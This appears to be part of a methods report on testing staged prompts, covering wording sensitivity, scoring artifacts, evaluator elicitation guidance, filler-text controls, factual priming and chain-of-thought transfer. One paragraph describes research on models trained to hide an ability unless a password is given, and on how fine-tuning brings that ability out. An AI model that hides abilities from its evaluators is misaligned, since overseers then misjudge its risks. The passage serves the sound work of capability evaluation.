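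*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 models on about 5,000 paraphrases of whole instructions, with 100 questions per paraphrase. The wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks in this part of the study. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger one's by 46%.

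Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a summary that suits the purpose. A developer who will use one chosen prompt cares about the best wording, while someone who cannot control how users phrase their requests cares about the average. For a staged prompt, this means comparing its best wording with the best plain wording, or its average with the plain average, because comparing the best staged wording with an average plain one inflates the gain. The best wording should be chosen on the development set. The gain for each wording is worth reporting separately, because the average gain could be four points even if two of the five wordings show a loss.

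### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Many of these differences may come from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across wordings was 28 points when they scored answers by the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

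People who checked a sample of the answers found that 73% of the questions had the same verdict in all 12 wordings, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA. The verdicts on the other 27% changed with the wording, but average accuracy barely moved because gains and losses largely cancelled out. A paired test would count these changes as disagreement, which makes small gains harder to confirm.

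*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) traced the problem to replies that the scoring program could not read. Across seven tasks and five formats, the average gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4. When the prompt asked for the answer as a JSON object, Phi-4 put formatting marks around it in 85% of replies. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies and scored the model at 0.7%. The experiment also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for the one format that asked for reasoning first, and a similar limit would make a staged prompt look worse than it is.

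The scoring method explains only part of the variation between wordings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the gap between two models on the network questions varied across wordings by a median of 25 points when they read the first token, and by five when they read the answer line. On questions about molecules and music, switching from one method to the other made almost no difference. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that listing the options in the prompt made models much more likely to answer with one of them, but lowered accuracy for some older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes sensitivity to wording as a well-documented weakness, though much of the evidence it cites comes from older models such as Llama 2.

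An easy precaution is to read, for each prompt, about 50 of the replies that the program marked wrong. If many of them are right, or contain no readable answer, the scoring needs fixing before the comparison is meaningful.

### Evaluators' guidance on elicitation

In tests for dangerous abilities, a weak prompt can make a model look safer than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It tells researchers to establish a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into development and report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also warns that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

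The 2026 NAAIMES document builds on this protocol and on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST. It recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and discarded, run each question several times and report the uncertainty of the results. Repetition is necessary even at a temperature of zero, because the provider's computing setup can still make replies vary. The document also recommends that evaluators hold everything else constant when testing whether one prompt works better than another, but it lets them adapt the prompt to each model when measuring the most a model can do, as long as the scoring stays the same.

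METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes guidelines in its *Autonomy evals guide* that are still at version 0.1. It tells evaluators to correct easily fixable failures even during the final test, because a developer or user could soon fix them too. METR acknowledges that this can overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat a real failure as fixable, and that they may still miss failures that more work would remove. The method suits an estimate of what a model could do, but it is risky in a comparison of prompts. If evaluators repaired replies to the staged prompt but not to the plain one, the measured gain would include the effect of the repairs.

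### What positive and null results support

If the staged prompt beats the baselines on new questions by more than chance would explain, the model can do the task better under that prompt. This is direct evidence of an ability, even if the model later fails with other prompts. If repeated sampling with the same amount of compute does equally well, the model still has the ability, but the staged prompt is not a better way to draw it out.

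A null result supports much less. If the interval is wide, such as −8 to 12 points, the experiment has not settled whether the prompt helps. A narrow interval, such as −1 to 1, shows that these prompts make little difference on questions of this kind, but even then the model may have the knowledge. NAAIMES notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model "tells you little" about what the model could do with a better one.

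Evaluators therefore use fine-tuning as a stronger check when wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability could do serious harm, for example when a developer wants to argue that a model cannot help with a dangerous task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes two common ways to support such an argument: prompting a version of the model trained only to be helpful, and fine-tuning the model on the task. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning worked best at bringing out the ability without the password. Giving the model solved examples and writing the start of its reply worked moderately well, and directly altering its internal activity did not work. These results may not apply to ordinary recall failures, because nobody trained the model to hide those facts.

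Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and access to the model's parameters or to a training service. It can also teach the model something new, so the training examples must leave out the facts in the test. Otherwise, success does not show what the model knew before. Even with those facts left out, a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge. In Yang, Zang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning succeeded where ordinary fine-tuning did not.

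## Testing whether the content of the first stage does the work

A paired test can show that a staged prompt raises accuracy, but not why. The first stage adds information to the second request and also makes it longer. Length alone could help, because a model performs computation on every token in its input and can use the results when it answers. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter keeps the length the same and changes the content.

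### Replacing the reasoning with filler

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues ran this kind of test on factual questions, using three models whose thinking mode can be switched on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model stores the same facts in both modes, so any difference must come from the text before the answer or from the mode itself. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". They sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

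Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew with k. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact, so breaking questions into steps seems unlikely to explain much of the gain there. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not clearly gain more than the rest, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

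Weaker models gained more. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the gain as the relative increase in pass@k, averaged over k from 1 to 100 with larger values of k counting for more:

gain = Σ k × (pass@k on − pass@k off) / (pass@k off), divided by Σ k

By this measure, Qwen3-32B gained the most. A relative measure favours models that start low, since a rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain, while a rise from 40% to 50% counts as only 25%. Even so, the result fits the idea that weaker models store facts they are bad at recalling.

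In the filler test, Gemini-2.5-Flash first wrote its reasoning as usual. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
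| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, so the comparison with it is approximate. On these figures, meaningless text produced about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. Over many attempts, however, real reasoning had a higher pass@k than any amount of filler.

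Another possible explanation for the filler result is that training made the model better at answering in thinking mode, whatever text the reasoning contains. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues also tried "Let me think." just once, with thinking mode still on. The repeated version did consistently better, so length matters as well as mode. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with thinking off and was also wrong after the short filler, but it correctly answered 2018 after the long one.

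On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew, with small fluctuations, up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

### Passing on only the recalled facts

Since filler did not account for the whole gain, Gekhman and colleagues next tested the content. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the facts from each piece of reasoning, then removed facts that only repeated the question. They also removed any statement that answered the question with either the correct answer or the model's own predicted answer.

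Without that last step, the model could copy the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how strong this effect can be by giving a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, worked solutions to 300 school mathematics problems. Introducing errors into the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed that line, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost always gave the wrong answer when correct working ended with a line stating a wrong answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model gave that wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

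Gekhman and colleagues gave the remaining facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash in two ways. In one version, they put the facts in the prompt and turned thinking mode off. This is a staged prompt in which thinking mode had served as the first stage. In the other version, they kept thinking mode on and replaced the reasoning with the facts. Each version had a control with filler of about the same length.

The facts worked clearly better than the filler in both versions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the facts did as well as full thinking, with far less text. The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea makes related ideas easier for a person to recall.

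In one example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal after its own list of the other nine, but not after filler. The training data probably included similar lists in which the tenth name came next, so the example resembles the completion test for encoding.

The filter let through facts that named the right person in another context, because the researchers regarded such mentions of the answer as part of recall. With a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less but still did considerably better than filler.

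These controls leave open whether the facts had to be relevant. The filler in the thinking-off version was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context.", repeated, which is very different from a list of true but unrelated facts. Liu and colleagues' random sentences are a closer control, but they used much older models. A more recent test comes from *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), on detecting values such as security or tradition in political texts. It splits the gain from background passages into two parts:

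total gain = (random passages − no passages) + (relevant passages − random passages)

Giving a language model random passages from a collection of moral texts, without training it on the task, made no measurable difference in two of three settings and helped slightly in the third. The model scored higher with relevant passages from the same collection than with random ones in all three settings, by 0.013 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. These passages came from a search, not from the model's own first stage, but the same comparison between relevant and random text works for facts the model generates.

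### False facts in the reasoning

If recalled facts help, false ones might do harm. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from 100 pieces of reasoning per question. They dropped any piece that contained no facts or included a fact that the search could not confirm or refute. They called a remaining piece clean if all its facts were correct.

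| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after clean reasoning | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Correct answers after reasoning with at least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

These gaps overstate the harm, because a hard question can cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer. A model with little information about an obscure musician is likely to get the musician's birthplace wrong in its reasoning and the record label wrong in its answer, even if the first error doesn't cause the second. The checking procedure may inflate the gaps further. Its instructions were to mark a fact as incorrect when the search found no evidence for it, and evidence is harder to find on obscure subjects. The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but 20 is a small sample.

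To address this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and faulty reasoning on the same question. They kept questions with at least ten examples of each kind and excluded those the model always or never answered correctly. For each question, they plotted the share of correct answers after faulty reasoning against the share after clean reasoning. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. For a line through the origin, a slope of 0.84 means a question with 50% correct answers after clean reasoning would have 42% after faulty reasoning.

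The gap within questions is therefore much smaller than the overall gap, at least on EntityQuestions, and some of it may be noise. A share based on as few as ten samples is imprecise, and random error in the values on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope would fall somewhat below 1 even if false facts had no effect. An average difference between the two shares would have been easier to interpret. This comparison also doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, which would require replacing a false fact with a true one and asking again.

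Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy a user could gain by filtering the model's reasoning. For each question, they calculated how often a randomly chosen sample would be right if it were drawn from all the samples, from those whose reasoning contained facts, or from those whose facts were all correct.

| Reasoning kept | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
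| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only with facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only with facts, all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Selecting for correct facts adds about three points on each set. On SimpleQA-Verified, two thirds of the gain comes from requiring some facts, correct or not, which is easy to check. Checking whether the facts are correct took a web search for each one, and someone who can search the web could look up the answer instead. The result is more useful to developers, who could reward accurate facts during training.

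### Why earlier studies found no benefit from filler

Before 2025, the evidence suggested that filler did nothing for ordinary language models. In a 2023 test reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, researchers replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's chain of thought with rows of dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. The rows ranged from no dots to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some. On algebra word problems, real reasoning had raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, so that gain must have come from the content of the reasoning, not its length.

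*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) summarised similar results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which did equally well with and without filler. It also warned that larger models might behave differently, and they do. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with a hidden intermediate step, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. The prompt contained five solved examples with filler, and the model had to answer without writing any working.

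| Task | Model | No filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Last letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

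Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters all worked about equally well on the first task, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. Filler placed before the question did not help. This would be expected if the benefit comes from extra computation, because a model that processes text from left to right cannot start processing a question before reaching it.

Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. In sums of two facts, they found the first fact encoded at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two facts were usually still there but the total was missing. The researchers then copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question into a second question that added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer in 13%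 of cases, so the filler positions carry information that the model uses.

Newer models benefit to different degrees. Qwen3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition. The kind of filler also matters. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on two sets of exam questions, mostly in smaller models, from inserting spaces, line breaks, full stops and similar tokens. But more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely lowered accuracy in all but one of the models.

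The old and new results are compatible if later models gained the ability to use filler. The experiments also used different prompts and tasks. The 2023 experiment used general multiple-choice questions, while Brauer and colleagues chose problems with a clear intermediate value. Either way, anyone testing a current model needs to run a filler control rather than rely on the old null results.

### Relevance and correctness

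Relevant text can also do worse than random text because it is more often wrong. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested a method that asks a model to write and solve a few similar problems before it solves the target problem. They changed the prompt so that GPT-3.5 wrote other kinds of problems instead. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and average accuracy over five other reasoning tasks.

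| Problems that the model had to write first | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Other reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Not applicable to the question | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random, from biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant problems did best on the other reasoning tasks but worst in mathematics, where even questions about photosynthesis worked better. Errors in the model's solutions to the generated problems may explain the mathematics results, which would otherwise suggest that the content is useless. When Qin and colleagues checked 50 of the generated MATH problems of each kind by hand, they found that GPT-3.5 had solved 86% of the random ones correctly but only 62% of the relevant ones, which tended to be harder.

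They also supplied the generated problems as solved examples, once with GPT-3.5's own answers and once with mostly correct answers from GPT-4. On MATH, the better answers raised accuracy from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant problems, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random problems of the same type. Relevant problems helped most once their answers were mostly correct. On GSM8K, all the corrected versions scored about 75%, so relevance made no difference. So when random text matches or beats a first stage, it is worth checking the first stage for errors before concluding that its content cannot help.

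### The dispute over image descriptions

The longest argument over content and length is about classification by description, in which CLIP compares a picture with descriptions that a language model wrote for each category. In 2023, Roth and colleagues replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words or characters. For example, "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape" became a caption ending in "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". They used 30 such captions per category and averaged CLIP's scores, as the original method does.

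They also tried several ways of spoiling the real descriptions. The table shows the average accuracy of a small version of CLIP over eight datasets, and the results for birds and satellite images.

| Text added to the category name | Average (%) | Birds (%) | Satellite images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 51.28 | 40.78 |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56 | 52.47 | 43.29 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 52.38 | 44.31 |
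| One random set of descriptions for all categories | 58.16 | 52.64 | 39.74 |
| The category's descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.55 | 52.18 | 40.48 |
| Another category's descriptions | 55.03 | 52.52 | 33.63 |

Random text performed almost exactly as well as the descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions led by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, which cancels some of the noise in CLIP's scores even if the added text means nothing.

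In the last row, however, swapping whole lists between categories lowered accuracy to 55.03%, below the score for names alone, so CLIP does respond to what the descriptions mean. Most of the loss came from satellite images, scenes and textures. Accuracy on birds and pets hardly changed, which suggests that CLIP got almost nothing from the descriptions there, right or wrong. If Roth and colleagues had run only the swapped control, they would have found a 3.5-point advantage for the right descriptions and might have concluded that the content caused the gain. The random control shows that the right content added nothing on average, so the 3.5 points measure the harm from wrong content.

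Roth and colleagues found that meaningful words did help. Adding one word for the general category, such as "food" or "bird", raised the average from 57.34% with names alone to 58.96%. With those words and the random text already in place, GPT-3's descriptions added another 0.7 points, and about half of that gain came from satellite images.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, replied with a test that prevents the averaging effect. The category name appears in just one caption, and the descriptions appear without it, as in "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. Random text can no longer produce slightly different versions of the name, so a gain has to come from the descriptions themselves.

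They also changed how categories get their descriptions. CLIP first picks the three most likely categories for a picture, using names alone. The method then gives each of these categories five descriptions from a pool of all the descriptions, choosing those that fit the category's own pictures better than pictures of the other two. It measures fit by CLIP's average scores on labelled pictures, between 20 and 1,000 per category. The table compares this selection with other ways of assigning descriptions.

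| Descriptions | Birds (%) | Satellite images (%) | Textures (%) | Flowers (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (name only) | 51.69 | 40.92 | 43.09 | 62.81 | 61.87 |
| Written for the category | 51.79 | 43.31 | 43.09 | 62.97 | 61.99 |
| Assigned at random | 52.00 | 41.46 | 43.24 | 62.81 | 61.88 |
| Selected against rivals | 53.80 | 49.89 | 47.23 | 66.37 | 62.57 |
| Selected from a pool labelled "random" | 52.31 | 40.82 | 44.73 | 66.12 | 62.18 |

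The language model's descriptions of each category did about as well as randomly assigned ones, except on satellite images. This agrees with Roth and colleagues. Selected descriptions gained two to nine points on four of the datasets, but less than one on ImageNet.

Labelled pictures give this method information that the language model never supplied. On flowers, selecting from the pool labelled "random" worked almost as well as selecting from real descriptions, so most of the gain there seems to come from the selection. On satellite images, the same pool brought no gain, which suggests that the content of the real descriptions mattered. But that dataset has no separate training pictures, so its nine-point gain is less certain than the others.

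The selected text does not always describe its category either. In Ma and colleagues' examples, the text selected for a crosshatched texture is "often surrounded by loose debris", and the text for clematis is "daisy-like flowers". CLIP's scores for these phrases help to separate the candidates in the labelled pictures, whether or not a person would consider the phrases true.

Another of their tests removed the category name. Using only the descriptions written for each category, CLIP identified 11.65% of ImageNet pictures and 3.47% of birds, compared with 0.08% and 0.43% when the descriptions were assigned at random. The descriptions contain information that CLIP can use, but the name already supplies most of it.

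Roth and colleagues showed that nonsense produces the same gain over names alone as descriptions do, so that gain is no evidence that the descriptions inform the model. Descriptions can add something when a method picks those that separate the likely candidates, as Ma and colleagues showed, but this requires labelled pictures. Neither result supports using a language model's list unfiltered. Both fit Esfandiarpoor and Bach's finding that descriptions of differences beat descriptions of shared attributes by a small but consistent margin.

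### Controls to run

The same comparisons work for an ordinary staged prompt and need no access to the model's internals. The experimenter runs the first stage once on every test question, saves the text and removes statements that give away the answer. The experimenter then runs the second stage several times with the same request, changing only the saved text.

| Control | What replaces the saved text | Meaning if accuracy stays as high |
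|---|---|---|
| Filler | A neutral phrase, repeated to the same length | Length or extra computation explains the gain |
| Random | Fluent, true sentences on unrelated subjects | Any text of this form would do |
| Shuffled | The same sentences in random order | The order of the sentences doesn't matter, but their content still might |
| Swapped | The text saved for another question | The format and general subject are enough, without facts for this question |

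The second stage should ask for the answer immediately, with thinking mode off. Otherwise, the model can make up for the missing content by reasoning again. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, removed the reasoning from competition mathematics problems and let DeepSeek-V3.1 reply freely. It still solved 46% of them, but it solved none when its reply had to continue from "Thus, the answer is".

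Some kinds of filler lower accuracy, which would make the real content look better than it is, so it is safer to try two, such as a repeated phrase and a count from 1 upwards. The filler belongs after the question, because Brauer and colleagues found no benefit when it came before. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a length-matched control of random text as standard practice for studies that compare prompts with and without solved examples. This control adds only one run per question.

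The effect of shuffling a text can depend on whether its lines or its words are shuffled. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the lines of a model's reasoning barely lowered accuracy in mathematics but lowered it by 2 to 10 points on programming problems. Shuffling all the words lowered accuracy far more on programming problems. In mathematics, it made no difference to two models but lowered the third's accuracy from 91% to 62%. The shuffled texts still contained the answer, so the models may only have had to find it. Reordering a list of separate facts should not lower accuracy. If shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't lower it either, the model may be responding to the names in the text rather than to the facts about them.

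In the **swapped** control, every question should receive the text of a different question. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which uses similar controls for text retrieved from a database, points out that another question's text can contain the right answer by coincidence. The experimenter should count how often this happens. For a list that contrasts two options, a stricter swap exchanges their descriptions, for example by giving the raven the crow's fan-shaped tail. If the answers don't change, the model is not using the contrast.

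Swapping content during training is a different test from swapping it in the prompt. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training. These models had learned to answer without valid written steps, so the result is weak evidence about how an ordinary model uses the facts in its prompt.

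In an invented example, the plain prompt scores 60%, filler 63%, random sentences 64%, swapped text 62%, shuffled sentences 70% and the original text 71%. Of the 11-point gain, three points come from length and one from having sentences of any kind. The other seven depend on facts about the question, and at most one of those comes from the order of the sentences. The swapped text scores lower than the random sentences, so it probably misled the model on some questions. Subtracting its score from the original's would give nine points, which overstates the contribution of the facts by two.

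Each of these differences needs its own paired test. If the original text and the random sentences give different results on 20% of the questions, confirming a seven-point difference takes about 320 questions. With 100, the experimenter probably could not tell whether the facts or the length had produced the gain.

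## Testing whether the gain carries over to other tasks

Controls for content and length can explain a gain on one set of questions, but they don't show whether the prompt would help with a different kind of question. A gain transfers if it persists on a task the prompt wasn't developed for. Researchers make two different claims about transfer, and readers often take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

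### A fixed prompt and a rewritten one

Let G(P, T) be the accuracy of staged prompt P on task T minus the plain prompt's accuracy on T. Suppose that someone developed prompt P_A on task A, and that P_B follows the same recipe but with wording and examples written for task B. The two claims are:

the fixed prompt transfers: G(P_A, B) > 0

the method transfers: G(P_B, B) > 0

The claim that the method transfers is easier to support, because whoever rewrites the prompt can look at questions from B and choose suitable demonstrations. Generated knowledge prompting, for example, used different demonstrations for each task, so its gains show that the method transfers, but not that a demonstration about penguins' wings would help with school science.

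PREP uses a generic request, so it is closer to a test of a fixed prompt. It gained 9 points over the plain prompt on the questions used to develop it, but an average of only 2 on the public datasets. Part of the difference may come from using the development questions to choose the prompt. The plain prompt also scored higher on the public datasets, which left less room for improvement.

A company that puts the same instructions in front of every customer's question needs that exact prompt to work on all of them, while someone with a single task and time to write a prompt for it needs only the method to carry over.

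### Chain of thought across many tasks

The broadest evidence concerns chain of thought, not requests for facts or distinguishing descriptions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with a plain prompt, which together contained 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 with a plain prompt. These figures describe the method rather than any single prompt, because each research team wrote prompts for its own tasks.

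The same researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets with similar prompts. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but were small or absent on tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. This agrees with Kojima and colleagues' null result on CommonsenseQA.

Outside mathematics and formal logic, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a significant gain under a strict threshold that accounted for the number of tests. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two sets of exam questions that include mathematics. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. On StrategyQA, 10 of the 14 models improved significantly.

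Sprague and colleagues also investigated what the written steps contribute. They had models write a formal plan for a problem, such as a Python program, and compared three ways of getting the answer from it. Having the model answer directly from the plan usually gave only a small part of the gain. Having it work through the plan step by step gave much more, and running the plan with outside software usually did best. The steps therefore help mainly by carrying out a calculation. If a task depends on such a calculation, a program is likely to be a better second stage than prompting the model again.

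*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models on five benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen-7B, plain (%) | Qwen-7B, chain of thought (%) | Average change, three models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 | 91.1 | +60.6 |
| MATH | 16.8 | 84.3 | +60.5 |
| MMLU | 74.1 | 78.7 | +3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 | 90.5 | +1.4 |
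| HumanEval | 74.4 | 45.7 | +1.2 |

The researchers had also expected chain of thought to lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it made little difference once they extracted the answers correctly. The average change for programming was small, but the changes in the three models were −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2 points, so the type of task alone does not determine the effect.

### Thinking mode across tasks

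Models trained to reason show a similar pattern, with more exceptions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested a model as a judge of other models' replies, with the judge's thinking on and off. In the reasoning category, the judge was right only with thinking on for 16.58% of items and only with it off for 1.72%, so thinking raised accuracy by about 15 points. On routine chat, it was right in both modes for 93.43% of items, which left little room for improvement.

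For sentiment analysis, *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports that thinking improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler sentiment tasks, it did worse than not thinking in 36 to 57% of comparisons.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains where thinking brings little or no benefit, and lists simple factual retrieval among the tasks that gain least. Gekhman and colleagues did find gains on single-fact questions, but they chose hard ones. Both results can hold if the simple questions concern facts that models already recall directly. "Factual questions" is therefore too broad a category for predicting a gain.

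Effects can also differ within one subject. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which uses school exercise data, the thinking version of a model was 3.4 points better at comparing how well questions separate stronger from weaker students, but 7.7 points worse at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that thinking helped on questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

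On questions about what other people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Limiting the length reduced the failures, so the extra text probably caused some of them. The correlation alone would not show this, because models may write more when a question is hard. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, also cite research suggesting that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data.

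Models in the same experiments often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. It helped to have them reason first and then match their conclusion to the options. Naming the options in the first stage improved descriptions of lookalike birds, but that benefit may not carry over to questions about beliefs.

### Tasks that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words

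Psychologists have found that people do worse on several tasks when they have to verbalise their thinking. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks to test whether chain of thought also harms a model's performance on them. The table shows accuracy on five of the six, first with a plain prompt and then with chain of thought.

| Task | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
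|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Matching faces | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
| Judging water levels in tilted glasses | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing the best of four similar apartments | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

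In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. People can learn to recognise such strings without being able to state the rules. In the face task, the model had to match a face to the same person among five faces that all fitted one verbal description. Written reasoning could add little to this task, because the most readily available words described all five faces.

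The sixth task was to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average with a plain prompt and 12.5 with chain of thought, and it often failed to finish within the limit of 15. With chain of thought, it got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score expected from following the 80% rule. When the prompt strongly directed the model to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as the plain prompt. The model had settled on the 80% rule in its reasoning, even though matching plates was easy to put into words.

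The other three tasks showed no consistent loss. Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that models differ from people in ways that matter for these tasks. For example, people struggle to remember dozens of facts about apartments, while a model has them all in its prompt.

To check whether psychology had helped them find harmful cases, they compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None of the 100,000 samples had a larger average loss than their results. The test overstates the certainty because it treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks. The largest loss they report, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it reflects other differences between the models as well as the effect of reasoning.

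Chain of thought can also hurt performance on tasks with rules that are easy to state. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used nine datasets where a model must work out a rule from a few solved examples and apply it to a new case. On average, the 16 models scored 5.1 points higher with plain prompts than with chain of thought, and the relative loss was greatest on symbolic puzzles.

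Models were worse at finding the rule than at applying one the researchers gave them. On one dataset, they found and applied the rule in 5.32% of cases, but reached the right answer with chain of thought in 16.65%. Many correct answers therefore followed an incorrect statement of the rule.

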